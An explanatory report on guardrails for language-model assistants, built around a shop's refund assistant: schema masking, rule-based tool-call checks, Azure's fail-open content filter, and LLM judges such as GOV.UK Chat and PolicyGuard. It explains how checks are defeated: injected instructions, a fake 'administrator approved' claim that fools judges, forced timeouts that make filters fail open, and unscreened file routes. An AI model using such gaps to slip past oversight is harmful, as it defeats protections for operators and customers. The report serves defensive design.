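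The draft changes the probabilities that the mask acts on. In the algebra example, once the draft had reached x = 14, the model gave "14" a probability of almost 1 in the answer field. If a draft for the kettle case ended with "damaged in transit" as the choice from the shop's list, the probability of starting the field with "damaged" might rise from 40% to 95%. Masking would then produce the right value 95% of the time.

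Reddy and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if it was also valid. On GSM8K, their method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 39.0% and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 49.4% to 73.9%. Across six models and four sets of problems, the average score rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

Lee and colleagues found that answering first and reformatting in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of their 72 combinations and worsened them in only two. Turning on the models' built-in thinking mode, which produces reasoning before the visible reply, improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the customer wait longer.

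In-Writing, the method in *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), avoids the second call. It lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then switches on the mask for the rest of the reply. The team tried two triggers, an opening brace and the token that ends a text. A brace can appear in the middle of a formula and start the record too early, so the safer version uses only the end token. When the model produces that token, the software makes it write the record before the reply ends. In the team's later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

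These are the results for Llama3-8B on GSM8K, on the last-letters task, and on a task that tracks people who keep swapping partners or objects:

| Method | GSM8K | Last letters | Swapped objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, answer found by a fixed phrase | 66.2% | 41.9% | 1.0% |
| JSON enforced from the start | 48.9% | 28.0% | 15.7% |
| Free text, answer extracted by a larger model | 74.7% | 70.1% | 27.0% |
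| In-Writing | 77.9% | 70.3% | 39.2% |

In-Writing beat plain free text partly because answers were hard to find in the prose. The 1.0% for swapped objects is far below what guessing would score on multiple-choice questions, so many replies must have lacked the expected phrase or given the answer in the wrong form.

The enforced JSON in this test included a field for reasoning, but the model still did badly on GSM8K. The prompts were probably part of the problem, because they came from an earlier benchmark that asked for an answer in prose. When the team later asked for JSON in the prompt and restricted the answer to a whole number, the same model scored 71.8% with the format enforced from the start.

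Letting the model reason first doesn't help if the schema doesn't allow the answer it reaches. Suppose the refund assistant correctly works out that the customer is due £80, but the schema caps the amount at £50. The mask blocks 80, so the model has to write something else, perhaps 50 or 8, and the wrong amount passes validation. It would be safer to let the model write 80 and have the wrapper send any amount over £50 to staff. The `decision` field also needs an option such as "escalate", or the mask will force a choice between "approve" and "deny" even when the model has concluded that a person should decide.

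## Fixed rules that decide which tool calls run

A valid refund record is only a proposal, and the wrapper determines whether the refund is paid. Many assistants act through tools, which are functions the wrapper offers to the model, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. The model requests a tool by writing a function call, also known as a tool call. The wrapper can intercept every call, check it with ordinary code and run the tool only if the call passes. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such a check a symbolic guardrail because it applies explicit rules instead of relying on a model's judgement.

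### A refund tool with five checks

Suppose the shop gives the assistant a tool called `refund` with three arguments: an order number, an amount in whole pence and a reason from a fixed list. The wrapper checks five things before it runs a call:

1. The arguments have the right types. An amount of "eighty pounds" fails.
2. The order belongs to the customer who is logged in. The tool has no argument for the customer's identity, because the wrapper takes it from the login session.
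3. The amount is no more than £50, and no more than the customer paid minus any earlier refunds.
4. The wrapper's own log shows that the assistant has looked up this order in this conversation and that the customer has confirmed this exact refund.
5. Some rule permits this kind of action. If none does, the wrapper refuses.

| The model proposes to | Result |
|---|---|
| refund £80 for the kettle | goes to staff, because it is over £50 |
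| refund £20 on another customer's order | refused, whatever the message claims |
| refund £12 for a missing lid, without looking up the order | refused until the assistant looks it up |
| change the bank account on the customer's profile | refused, because no rule permits it |
| refund £12 for the lid, after the lookup and the confirmation | runs |

The second check is only as reliable as the source of the identity. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the rule for cancelling an airline ticket compares the ticket's owner with a user ID that the model supplies. A misled model could supply the owner's ID and pass the check, unless another rule ties that ID to the logged-in session, which text in the conversation cannot change.

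Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a checker with three kinds of rule. A permit authorises a class of actions, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks an action outright. A call runs only if:

at least one permit holds AND every requirement holds AND no forbid applies AND no check ended in an error

The last condition matters for rules that contain a "not". If a permit covers accounts that are not on the fraud list and the list fails to load, a program that doesn't check for the failure would search an empty list, fail to find the account and pay. LEANGUARD treats the missing list as an error and fails closed. The airline rules in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) fail open if their own code crashes, so that bugs in the rules don't cause false blocks. In a refund tool, fraudsters could exploit such crashes as they could timeouts.

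LEANGUARD also records each approved call before the tool runs. If the payment service times out, the money may already have left, so the record stops the assistant from trying again. A customer's confirmation works once and only for the details on the screen, so approving a £12 refund can't authorise a £42 refund or a second £12 refund.

The team wrote the checker in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that the checker's decisions always match a separate definition of what the rules mean. The proof doesn't show that the shop wrote the right rules.

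### How much of a policy rules can enforce

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of AI agents. In 61% of them, the agent received no security or safety requirements. Another 24% set only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Seven benchmarks had requirements that someone could check against the agent's actions.

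The team analysed two of those seven: the airline tasks in τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, and CAR-bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant. They also analysed MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. MedAgentBench had no such policy, so they asked GPT-5.2 to write one and added requirements from an automated hazard analysis.

Fixed rules could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. They could enforce 42 of 51 for the airline assistant, 17 of 18 for the car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements, such as comparing an argument with a stored record or having ordinary code ask the user to confirm. The other five needed rules about the order of actions or the flow of information. The researchers themselves judged what was enforceable, and a policy written by a model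 may differ from one that a hospital would write.

The other 26% fell into four groups: the agent's tone, not making things up, following a set procedure in conversation, and common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program can't reliably recognise an explicit request. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this rule, but the rule would turn away most people who ask in a normal sentence.

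They then ran the benchmarks with and without the rules. The prompt contained the full policy in both cases.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, without rules | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the rules switched on, the violation rate was zero in every test, because the rules used to count violations also blocked them. The car benchmark's broader score for following the policy, which relies partly on a model's judgement, rose from 0.83 to 0.97. The gains in task success were statistically significant for the car and medical tests but not for the airline test.

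### Why blocking an action can help finish a task

The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the airline's policy forbids. Reddy, Challaram and Basu found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures on these tasks left the database in the wrong state, with no error message to alert the agent. When a rule blocks the call and returns a reason, the agent can try something else. Four rules raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 new random seeds produced nearly the same gain.

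The benefit disappears where the tools already refuse forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks of that kind, success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Sankar and colleagues tested five models across retail, airline and telecom tasks. Overall success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the checker only reported that a call had not run. When it also explained which rule the call had broken, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the result without rules. Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, and guarded agents made none.

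Rules that permit too little block much more legitimate work. In a separate test of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model their own instructions, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents had permission only to read data, so the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

### What a gate can guarantee

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies a runtime check can enforce. A gate, in his terms, receives each proposed action before it runs, along with a record of the actions that have already taken effect. It can allow the action, block it or substitute another. Ray assumes that actions are irreversible.

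A policy divides all possible sequences of actions into those that comply and those that don't. It is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and no later action can repair it. "Never refund more than £50" is a safety property, because a £51 refund breaks it immediately.

Ray then defines two things that a good gate should do. A sound gate never lets the policy be broken, whatever the model proposes. A transparent gate runs every action unchanged if the whole proposed sequence complies. His main theorem is that a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when two conditions hold:

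- The policy is a safety property.
- The gate can work out, from its memory and the facts available to it, whether the next action would break the policy.

If both conditions hold, the gate follows the policy's rules step by step and refuses any action that would break them.

The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. However long the shop waits, the confirmation could still arrive, so there is no definite point of violation. The gate has to let the payment through, because blocking it would stop customers who were about to confirm. If no confirmation ever comes, the money has gone and the policy is broken. The shop can avoid the problem by requiring the customer to confirm before any payment runs.

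The theorem also assumes that the facts available to the gate are true. Ray illustrates this with an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. The gate can guarantee a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping running totals, if the date comes from a trusted clock. It can also guarantee that the assistant sends nothing after the user withdraws access, which takes a single yes-or-no flag. But to enforce a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, the gate needs a judge to recognise personal data, and that judge is usually a model, which can be wrong.

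A judge's scores allow only certain combinations of misses and false blocks. Ray applies a standard result from statistics to show that no cut-off or wrapper can do better than the best of these combinations without more information. He tested the model Gemma-2-9B on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With its cut-off set for a 10% target, the model missed 1% of the attackers' instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

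A product's label doesn't show how well it will do on a particular kind of violation. Ray tested Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's classifier for harmful content, on two sets of examples:

| Examples | Violations flagged | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 60 actions that Ray's project selected and labelled | 85% | 9% |
| 132 AgentDojo instructions, 35 of them from attackers | 54% | 10% |

Ray attributes the gap to the classifier's training on harmful content, which only partly overlaps with violations of an agent's policy. The AgentDojo test also gave the judges only instructions, rather than tool calls with their history. An attacker's request to send money can look identical to a customer's if the judge's input doesn't show who wrote it.

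Attackers can also change what a judge reads. When Ray added a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action, misses rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges in that test. The same claim wouldn't affect a payment limit, because the code that adds up the payments doesn't read it.

### When a rule overrules the model

A wrapper can use a model for unclear cases and fixed rules for obvious ones. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from a company that makes software for running multi-step programs, does this for posts that users submit to a website. Claude first classifies the text as "safe", "review" or "block" and gives its reasons. Ordinary code then looks for email addresses, phone numbers and banned keywords:

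- If Claude has already chosen "block", that verdict stands.
- If no rule matches, Claude's verdict also stands.
- If a rule matches, the verdict becomes "block", and the code stores Claude's original verdict and reasoning with it.

In the recipe's example, a user praises a product and invites readers to email him for a special deal. Claude classifies the message as safe because it seems harmless, though promotional. The code then finds the email address and blocks the message. Anyone reviewing the decision can see that the rule overrode Claude's classification, and why.

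A rule in this recipe can only make the verdict stricter. An attacker who tricks Claude into answering "safe" still can't get an email address past the rule, and a faulty rule can't release a message that Claude has blocked. But nothing corrects Claude when it blocks a harmless message. The shop would also need to change the rules before using them, because many honest refund requests contain a phone number or an email address.

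Another weakness is that the rules run only after Claude has replied. If all three attempts to reach Claude fail, the program ends in an error without applying the rules, so even a message with an obvious email address gets no verdict. Running the rules first would avoid this and save the cost of some model calls, but the record of a blocked message would lack the model's assessment.

### What the rules can't see

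A model can make the same tool call for a customer whose kettle arrived broken and for one who dropped theirs at home. A rule can check the order, the amount and the date, but not whether the customer is honest.

Rules can take some account of what a user wants. In *Sapien* (2026), a model reads the user's task before the agent starts and writes a policy for that task alone. Fixed code then checks every call against the policy. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page can't loosen the policy, because the agent reads the page only after the policy is complete. But the model may misunderstand the task. Hong and colleagues object that such policies bring back the unreliability that fixed rules were supposed to remove.

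Fixed rules work well against lies about facts that the database records. In one airline task, the customer gives a false account to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agents succeeded in all 16 runs with Reddy, Challaram and Basu's rules, which read the booking itself, and in at most one of 16 without them. But if the record is wrong, the rule's decision will be wrong too. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, a model stood in for the screen on which customers confirm an action. The model sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly, and LEANGUARD accepted the record as evidence.

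A badly written rule makes the same mistake every time. Reddy, Challaram and Basu checked each block against the correct solution to the task. All 161 blocks made by their cancellation rule were correct, but only two of the 42 made by their baggage rule were. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing rules with scenarios that other people have written. Software can also check rules, but Ray proves that no program can always tell whether a set of rules will ever block anything if the rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up. A program can always tell in a more limited language, which still covers spending limits and withdrawn access.

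Rules on tools also don't control what the assistant tells the customer. The shop's assistant could promise an £80 refund that its rules would then block. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, doesn't cover what the assistant says. In customer-service and travel tests, Sankar and colleagues found that attacks whose harm lay in the reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with a guard and 41.0% without it. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

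A refusal can also affect the rest of the run. In one of Reddy, Challaram and Basu's tasks, the agent kept running into the same rule and never found a permitted way to finish. Ray compared 389 pairs of runs, each with one run that had a gate using a small model as its judge and one that had no gate. In 34 pairs the attack succeeded only without the gate, but in five it succeeded only with it, because the refusal had changed what the agent did next.

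### Harm in permitted steps

The £50 limit applies to each refund separately, so a customer with ten orders could collect ten refunds of £45. The shop could add the kind of running total that Ray describes, with a limit of £100 per customer per day. It would then pay two of these refunds, worth £90, and stop the third. The total has to include refunds still in progress, or two simultaneous requests could both be approved and together exceed the limit.

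Someone with 20 accounts could still collect £1,800 in a day. A daily limit for the whole shop would cap that loss, but fraudsters could use it up early in the day and leave honest customers without refunds.

Checking totals doesn't help when the harm comes from combining different tools. Suppose one rule lets customers change their delivery address and another lets them request a replacement for a broken item. A thief with a stolen password could use both to have a new kettle sent to his own house. The shop could block replacements for a day after any change of address, but only if somebody has thought of this trick. Refusing by default blocks actions that nobody considered, but it doesn't block unforeseen combinations of permitted actions.

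## Azure's content filter, which lets text through when it fails

The shop writes its own refund rules, but it may rely on its model provider to check text for harmful content. The provider then decides what happens when that check fails. Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft's cloud customers use OpenAI's models, filters text by default but returns the text anyway if the filter fails.

### The filter's place in a request

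According to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, classification models check both the prompt and the reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Customers choose the severity at which the filter blocks text, and can add other classifiers, such as one that detects attempts to override the model's instructions.

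The wrapper reads the outcome from the response's HTTP status code and a field called `finish_reason`. A status of 200 means the request succeeded, and 400 means something was wrong with it.

| What happens | Status | What the wrapper receives |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the prompt | 400 | An error and no reply |
| The filter blocks the reply | 200 | Usually no text, and a `finish_reason` of `content_filter` |
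| Prompt and reply both pass | 200 | The reply, and a `finish_reason` of `stop` or `length` |
| The filter is down or too slow | 200 | The unfiltered reply, with an error object inside the response |

The behaviour in the last row was the same in October 2024, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. It may since have changed on Foundry, Microsoft's newer platform for building AI applications. Neither Microsoft's June 2026 overview of Foundry's guardrails nor its May 2026 guide to configuring them mentions what happens when a filter is down. A developer who needs to know would have to ask Microsoft.

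Shortened, and with a reply from the refund assistant put in, Microsoft's sample of an unfiltered response looks like this:

```json
{
  "choices": [{
    "text": "We have refunded your kettle.",
    "finish_reason": "stop",
    "content_filter_results": {
      "error": {
        "code": "content_filter_error",
        "message": "The contents are not filtered"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

A wrapper that looks only at the status and `finish_reason` can't distinguish this reply from one that passed the filter. Microsoft therefore advises developers to check that the response contains no error object.

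### A check that misses the error

That advice works only if the wrapper checks the right field for the error. In the 2026 documentation, the error is inside `content_filter_results`. In the 2024 version, it is inside `content_filter_result`, without the final "s", although the same page uses the plural name for ordinary results.

The difference appears in real responses too. A developer posting as henry_coding101 in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (2025) printed a response that contained both fields. The singular one held the error, and the plural one was present but empty. Suppose the shop's programmer has read the 2026 documentation and writes this:

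```python
if "error" in choice["content_filter_results"]:
    send_to_staff(choice)
else:
    send_to_customer(choice)
```

When the program receives that developer's response, it finds no error in the empty field and sends the unfiltered text to the customer. It doesn't crash, because the field exists. Tests with ordinary replies wouldn't reveal the fault either.

The shop could check both names, but the program would still fail open if Microsoft renamed the field again. It is safer to require evidence that the filter ran:

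```python
CATEGORIES = ("hate", "sexual", "violence", "self_harm")

def filter_verdict(choice):
    if choice.get("finish_reason") == "content_filter":
        return "deny"
    results = choice.get("content_filter_results") or {}
    for name in CATEGORIES:
        result = results.get(name) or {}
        if result.get("filtered") is not False:
            return "no verdict"
    return "allow"

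if filter_verdict(choice) == "allow":
    send_to_customer(choice)
else:
    send_to_staff(choice)
```

This version never looks for an error. It releases a reply only if all four categories are present and each is marked as not filtered. The three approaches treat the same responses differently:

| Response | Looks for an error in the plural field | Looks for an error in the singular field | Requires four results |
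|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the plural field | Holds the reply | Releases it | Holds it |
| Error in the singular field, plural field empty | Releases it | Holds it | Holds it |
| Neither field present | Releases it | Releases it | Holds it |
| Four clean results in the plural field | Releases it | Releases it | Releases it |

If the shop requires filter results, it would hold every reply when they are missing. Azure lists the four categories only when annotations, its name for these details, are switched on, and older versions of the interface don't always return them. The shop would also hold every reply if Microsoft renamed a category, but staff would notice within minutes. The 2024 documentation already spells one category both `self_harm` and `self-harm`.

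The wrapper should apply the same test to the prompt's filter results, which Azure returns in a separate list called `prompt_filter_results`. In henry_coding101's response, the filter had checked the prompt but not the reply.

Streaming, in which the customer sees a reply while the model is still writing it, makes failing closed harder. By default, Azure collects the text in chunks and filters each chunk before releasing it. The 2024 documentation also lists, as a preview, an asynchronous filter for approved Azure customers. It sends text immediately and checks it afterwards, so a warning can arrive up to about 1,000 characters after the harmful passage. The wrapper could hold back the text until the filter results arrived, but this would lose the speed that the asynchronous filter is meant to provide.

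### Reports of filters that stayed off

Some developers have reported errors that lasted longer than a brief outage. The threads contain no confirmed explanation from Microsoft, and these individual accounts don't show how common the problem is.

In the title of the post, henry_coding101 wrote that the result was "always" an error. The developer had added a blocklist with one entry, a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting that the models had not recognised as sensitive. The list blocked prompts containing the term but not replies containing it. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described a script that had worked the day before but now returned the error. The script received no text, although the service had counted 1,192 tokens of output. Another participant reported having the same error for four days.

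Doumerc (2024), in *How to explain the difference of behavior of Content filters*, reported that a filter with identical settings worked in Azure's Sweden Central region but never triggered in two others. The name of the result field also had an extra "s" only where the filter seemed not to work. If these accounts are accurate, a wrapper tested in one region could behave differently in another. Retrying wouldn't help much with an error that lasts for days, so a wrapper that fails closed would need a second filter or enough staff to handle the held replies.

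### The case for failing open

Suppose the filter is available 99.9% of the time and the service handles a million requests a day. On average, 1,000 requests a day then get no verdict. The service lets these through unfiltered if it fails open and refuses them if it fails closed. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, failing open releases about one harmful reply a day that a perfect filter would have caught, while failing closed stops that reply along with about 999 harmless ones.

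Outages also tend to come in long stretches. If a year's downtime came all at once, it would last almost nine hours and affect about 365,000 requests. A shop that failed closed would lose its assistant for most of a business day because of a fault in a filter that rarely flags messages about kettles.

Other protections keep working during such an outage. Most commercial models have some training to refuse harmful requests, and the shop's £50 limit applies whether or not the text filter is running. Microsoft also monitors Azure separately for misuse, though this may reveal a problem only after the shop's customer has seen the text. A provider that serves many businesses has a further reason to return the text with an error attached, because each business can then decide whether to use it. The documentation doesn't give Microsoft's reasons for this design.

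Penserai's software blocks by default, but the company accepts in *LLM Guardrails* that failing open is right when a missed action would do more harm than a bypassed check. Its example is an advisory check on an internal process that must keep running when an outside model is unavailable. Penserai recommends adding a comment to the settings file so that later operators know the choice was deliberate.

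### The case against it

Failing open is easy to overlook, because a shopper who receives an unfiltered reply can't tell that the filter was off. The shop may not find out either, unless its wrapper checks for the error. Azure lets the businesses that use it choose whether to fail open, but a business that doesn't know about the error object will do so by default.

The arithmetic above also assumes that the 1,000 unfiltered requests are typical. They may not be if an attacker can force timeouts, as with the shop's fraud check. Penserai warns of oversized prompts and of text that makes the checking model reason for a long time. Microsoft's overview gives no time limit for the filter, and none of the accounts above describes such an attack on Azure. But if one worked, far more than one in 1,000 of the unfiltered requests would produce a harmful reply.

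A service can reduce the damage from either policy by keeping a simpler check that doesn't depend on the same server. AISIX, an API7 gateway that relays requests between applications and model providers, can search for keywords and personal data without calling an outside service. If a remote classifier fails open, these local checks can still block a message. They would catch a known phrase or a card number, but not a threat in unfamiliar words.

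### Defaults in other products

Several other products document what they do when a check can't finish, and some, like Claude Code's auto mode, deny the action.

| Product | What it checks | Default after a failed check | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Prompts and replies | Returns the text with an error object | The wrapper must inspect the response |
| Mend's guardrail library | Model requests and replies | Continues and records `execution_failed=True` | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
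| Penserai's Acteon | Actions such as sending a message | Blocks | `fail_open = true` |
| Prisma AIRS plugin for the agent OpenClaw | Messages and tool calls | Blocks | `fail_closed: false` |
| API7's AISIX | Requests and replies | Blocks | `fail_open: true`, with a separate setting for some replies |

Mend's *Error handling* calls the setting that continues after an error "fail-safe" and the one that stops "fail-secure". A developer who knows Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults", under which a system denies access by default, could choose "fail-safe" by mistake. The "fail-secure" setting works by raising an exception, an error that interrupts the program. If the shop's code catches every exception and carries on, the assistant still fails open.

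Two of the products have reversed their defaults. Acteon let actions through after an error in versions up to 0.1.x, and AISIX did the same with requests before version 0.11.0. If an AISIX settings file omits the option, that upgrade switches the behaviour after an error from letting requests through to blocking them. Setting the option explicitly avoids this.

"Blocks" can also mean different things within one product. According to cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, the Prisma AIRS plugin's response to a failed scan depends on which part of the plugin is running. One part keeps the user's message out of the conversation history, another replaces the agent's reply with an apology, and another stops a tool call. Another adds a warning to be extremely cautious to the model's context, which the model could fail to follow.

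The plugin will not start with `fail_closed` switched on if the model is allowed to decide whether to run a scan. If the model skipped the scan during an outage, no scan would fail, so the setting would never take effect.

### Routes that no filter covers

The same problem arises whenever data takes a path where no check runs. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* states that AISIX never screens its Files routes, which applications use to upload and download files, regardless of which guardrails the operator has attached or how `fail_open` is set.

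Suppose the shop uses AISIX with a keyword rule that blocks bank card numbers, and sets it to fail closed. A customer who types a card number into the chat gets an error. But if the number is in a customer's letter that the assistant uploads as a file, the gateway forwards the file unchanged. Changing the failure setting would not help, because the filter has not failed. API7 recommends screening files before they reach the gateway.

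AISIX has another gap when an operator groups several models and sends requests to the group. A guardrail attached to one of those models doesn't run when a request reaches that model through the group. AISIX also doesn't scan the reasoning that a model generates before its answer, which matters if the shop displays or stores that reasoning.

TrueFoundry, another gateway, doesn't apply guardrails to text-to-speech, speech-to-text or realtime requests, and checks replies only when streaming is off. Azure's filter doesn't cover audio models such as Whisper. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its underlying model. Foundry therefore won't scan an agent's tool calls for violence if the agent's guardrail lacks that control, even if the model's guardrail checks for violence.

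The shop can look for such gaps by choosing a harmless test phrase that its rules should block and sending it through every route it uses, including chat, uploads, speech and tool results. It should repeat the test after each upgrade. API7 stopped scanning generated reasoning on three routes, so a test from the year before could give false reassurance.

### Counting the checks that didn't happen

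Penserai advises operators to set an alarm on guardrail errors before setting one on the share of requests the guardrail denies. Suppose a guardrail normally denies 200 of 10,000 requests an hour, or 2%. An attacker then sends 100 more requests that it would have denied, but forces them to time out. The guardrail still denies about 2% of requests (200 of 10,100), while the error count rises by 100.

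Penserai's sample alarm goes off when errors average more than 0.1 a second over five minutes. At a million requests a day, that is about 0.9% of traffic, so the ordinary failures of a filter with 99.9% availability wouldn't trigger it. But an attacker who forced one timeout every 20 seconds could get 4,320 unchecked requests through in a day without triggering it either. The shop would need a second alarm on the daily total, or on repeated failures from the same account.

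When a guardrail fails open, AISIX records the reason, such as a timeout at a particular service, and keeps a running count of these bypasses. An empty record doesn't prove that a check took place, because AISIX doesn't record the missing check for uploads through the Files routes or for streamed replies that an operator has allowed through after they exceeded the gateway's buffer.

Azure's customers have to do this counting in their own wrappers. The shop could log every "no verdict" from the function above, then compare the number of replies it sent with the number that received an explicit "allow". If it sent a million replies and logged 999,000 "allow" verdicts, 1,000 went out unchecked, either because the filter failed or because it was never turned on for the route those replies took.

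## Guardrails that are language models: GOV.UK Chat and PolicyGuard

Azure's filter sorts text into categories that Microsoft defined. A developer who needs a different rule, such as "don't give legal advice", can write it in plain English and use a language model to apply it. The check then has the same weaknesses as the model whose output it checks. It can return different verdicts on the same text, it makes the user wait for another model call, and it can return a paragraph of comment when the wrapper is written to read one word.

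### GOV.UK Chat's check on answers

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using guidance from the British government's website. The Government Digital Service is opening it to all users of the GOV.UK app, according to its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

The design record *Output guardrails* (2024) explains why the team added a check on the chatbot's answers. Red-team testers, who try to make a system misbehave, had exposed problems that the team didn't think it could fix by rewriting the prompt. The team considered making a separate model call for each rule. This would show clearly which rule an answer had broken, but it would cost more, take longer and use more of the provider's rate limits. A single call covering every rule would be cheaper and faster, but its prompt would be more complex and so more likely to fail. Fine-tuning a model would require a large set of examples. With a pilot deadline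 approaching, the team chose to check each answer with a single call to GPT-4o, which had shown good accuracy in tests.

The number of calls also affects how often a verdict is missing. Suppose the refund shop has five rules and each call has an independent 1% chance of returning nothing usable. If each rule gets its own call, at least one verdict is missing in about 4.9% of cases. If a single call checks all five rules, this falls to 1%, but the wrapper then has no verdict on any of them when the call fails.

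*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, documentation that the team updated in April 2026, gives the format of the verdict. The model returns `False | None` if an answer breaks no rule, and `True | "3, 4"` if it breaks rules 3 and 4. The software then converts the numbers into rule names. A separate check searches the user's question for attempts to get around the chatbot's instructions and returns a pass or fail value.

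Neither document specifies what happens when a guardrail times out or returns an unreadable verdict. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that users receive an answer only once the guardrails have passed it, which suggests that the system fails closed. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* describes a decision to keep the prompts private but make the business logic public, so the code should show what happens in these cases.

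A wrapper that looked only for "True" would fail open if the check returned "I can't assess this", so it should require an exact `False | None` before it releases an answer. The wrapper also needs to handle contradictions such as `False | "3"` and rule numbers that don't exist.

In 2024, the team planned to pay particular attention to false blocks and considered misses acceptable in a closed pilot. That reasoning no longer applies to a service open to all users of the app. The 2026 account describes guardrails before and after generation, which the team developed with content designers, legal advisers and red teams. It doesn't give miss or false block rates for these guardrails.

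### How often verdicts change

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how stable such verdicts are. They gave five models a safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. They ran each prompt three times at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most stable, with pairs of runs disagreeing 0.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini was the least stable, at 6.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, was only slightly more stable than GPT-5.4-mini, at 6.3%.

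Unreadable verdicts were a bigger problem for Gemini 3 Flash. The team asked for JSON in the prompt but didn't enforce a schema. Even with up to two retries, 55 of 300 cases had too few readable verdicts to measure the model's stability on them.

Changes are much more common in close cases. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better of two answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature zero. The verdict never changed for 40 of the prompts, but for the other ten, pairs of runs disagreed 32% of the time. If a verdict has two possible values, about one run in five went the other way. These figures may be too low, because the provider could have returned some stored replies instead of running the model again.

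Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more consistent, but by different amounts for different models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini's rate was still 50% at temperature 0.

The wording of the policy can also affect the verdicts. Weng and colleagues reworded their policy, and three human annotators confirmed that each version had the same meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front changed a larger share of verdicts than repeating the original prompt did, by up to 9.1 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such effect. Developers should therefore retest a guardrail after rewording its prompt, even if the rules stay the same.

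### PolicyGuard's four ways to block

PolicyGuard (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) looks for passwords, personal data and confidential business information in the prompts that programmers send to coding agents. Its rules are in a plain-text file of 106 lines. Before the coding model receives a prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b applies the rules and returns a JSON record with a decision of ALLOW, BLOCK or REVIEW. PolicyGuard fails closed in four situations.

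If the model takes longer than 10 seconds, PolicyGuard blocks the prompt. In the main test, half of the replies arrived within 0.67 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, so replies should rarely reach the limit unless something has broken. During an outage, a programmer could wait 10 seconds for every refusal. A limit of 2.4 seconds would shorten that wait but time out one prompt in 20, raising the false block rate from 3% to about 8%.

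Invalid JSON, a reply with no recognised decision, and an API error (such as a network fault, a failed login or an unavailable service) also lead to a block. The fourth rule blocks the prompt if the model returns an unrecognised value, such as "PROBABLY_FINE".

Park and colleagues justify these rules by arguing that a missed secret leaves the company for good, while a false block only inconveniences a programmer. The argument is strong for customer records, which nobody can take back, and weaker for a password that the company can replace within minutes. It also depends on programmers putting up with the delay. If an outage blocks every prompt for an afternoon, some may paste their code into an unfiltered chatbot.

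PolicyGuard was tested on 927 synthetic prompts, of which 368 contained something it should stop. It missed 13 of these (3.5%) and wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 harmless ones (3.0%). Seven of the false blocks were questions about procedures, such as how to replace API keys. Five of the misses were prompts like "use the prod key from vault", which mention a secret without revealing it, so some people would not count them as leaks.

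PolicyGuard made no errors on a separate set of 217 prompts that the policy's author had never seen. This set was probably easier than the main one. If it had been equally hard and errors were independent, the chance of a perfect score would have been less than one in 1,000.

The main test also departed from the rule about invalid JSON. Of the 927 replies, 834 were valid JSON, and the software used a fallback method to extract decisions from the other 93. If PolicyGuard had blocked all 93, and malformed replies were equally common for harmless and sensitive prompts, the false block rate would have risen from 3% to about 13%. A fallback parser can be reasonable, but it becomes part of the guardrail. One that searches for the word "ALLOW" could let a prompt through when the reply is "I cannot ALLOW this".

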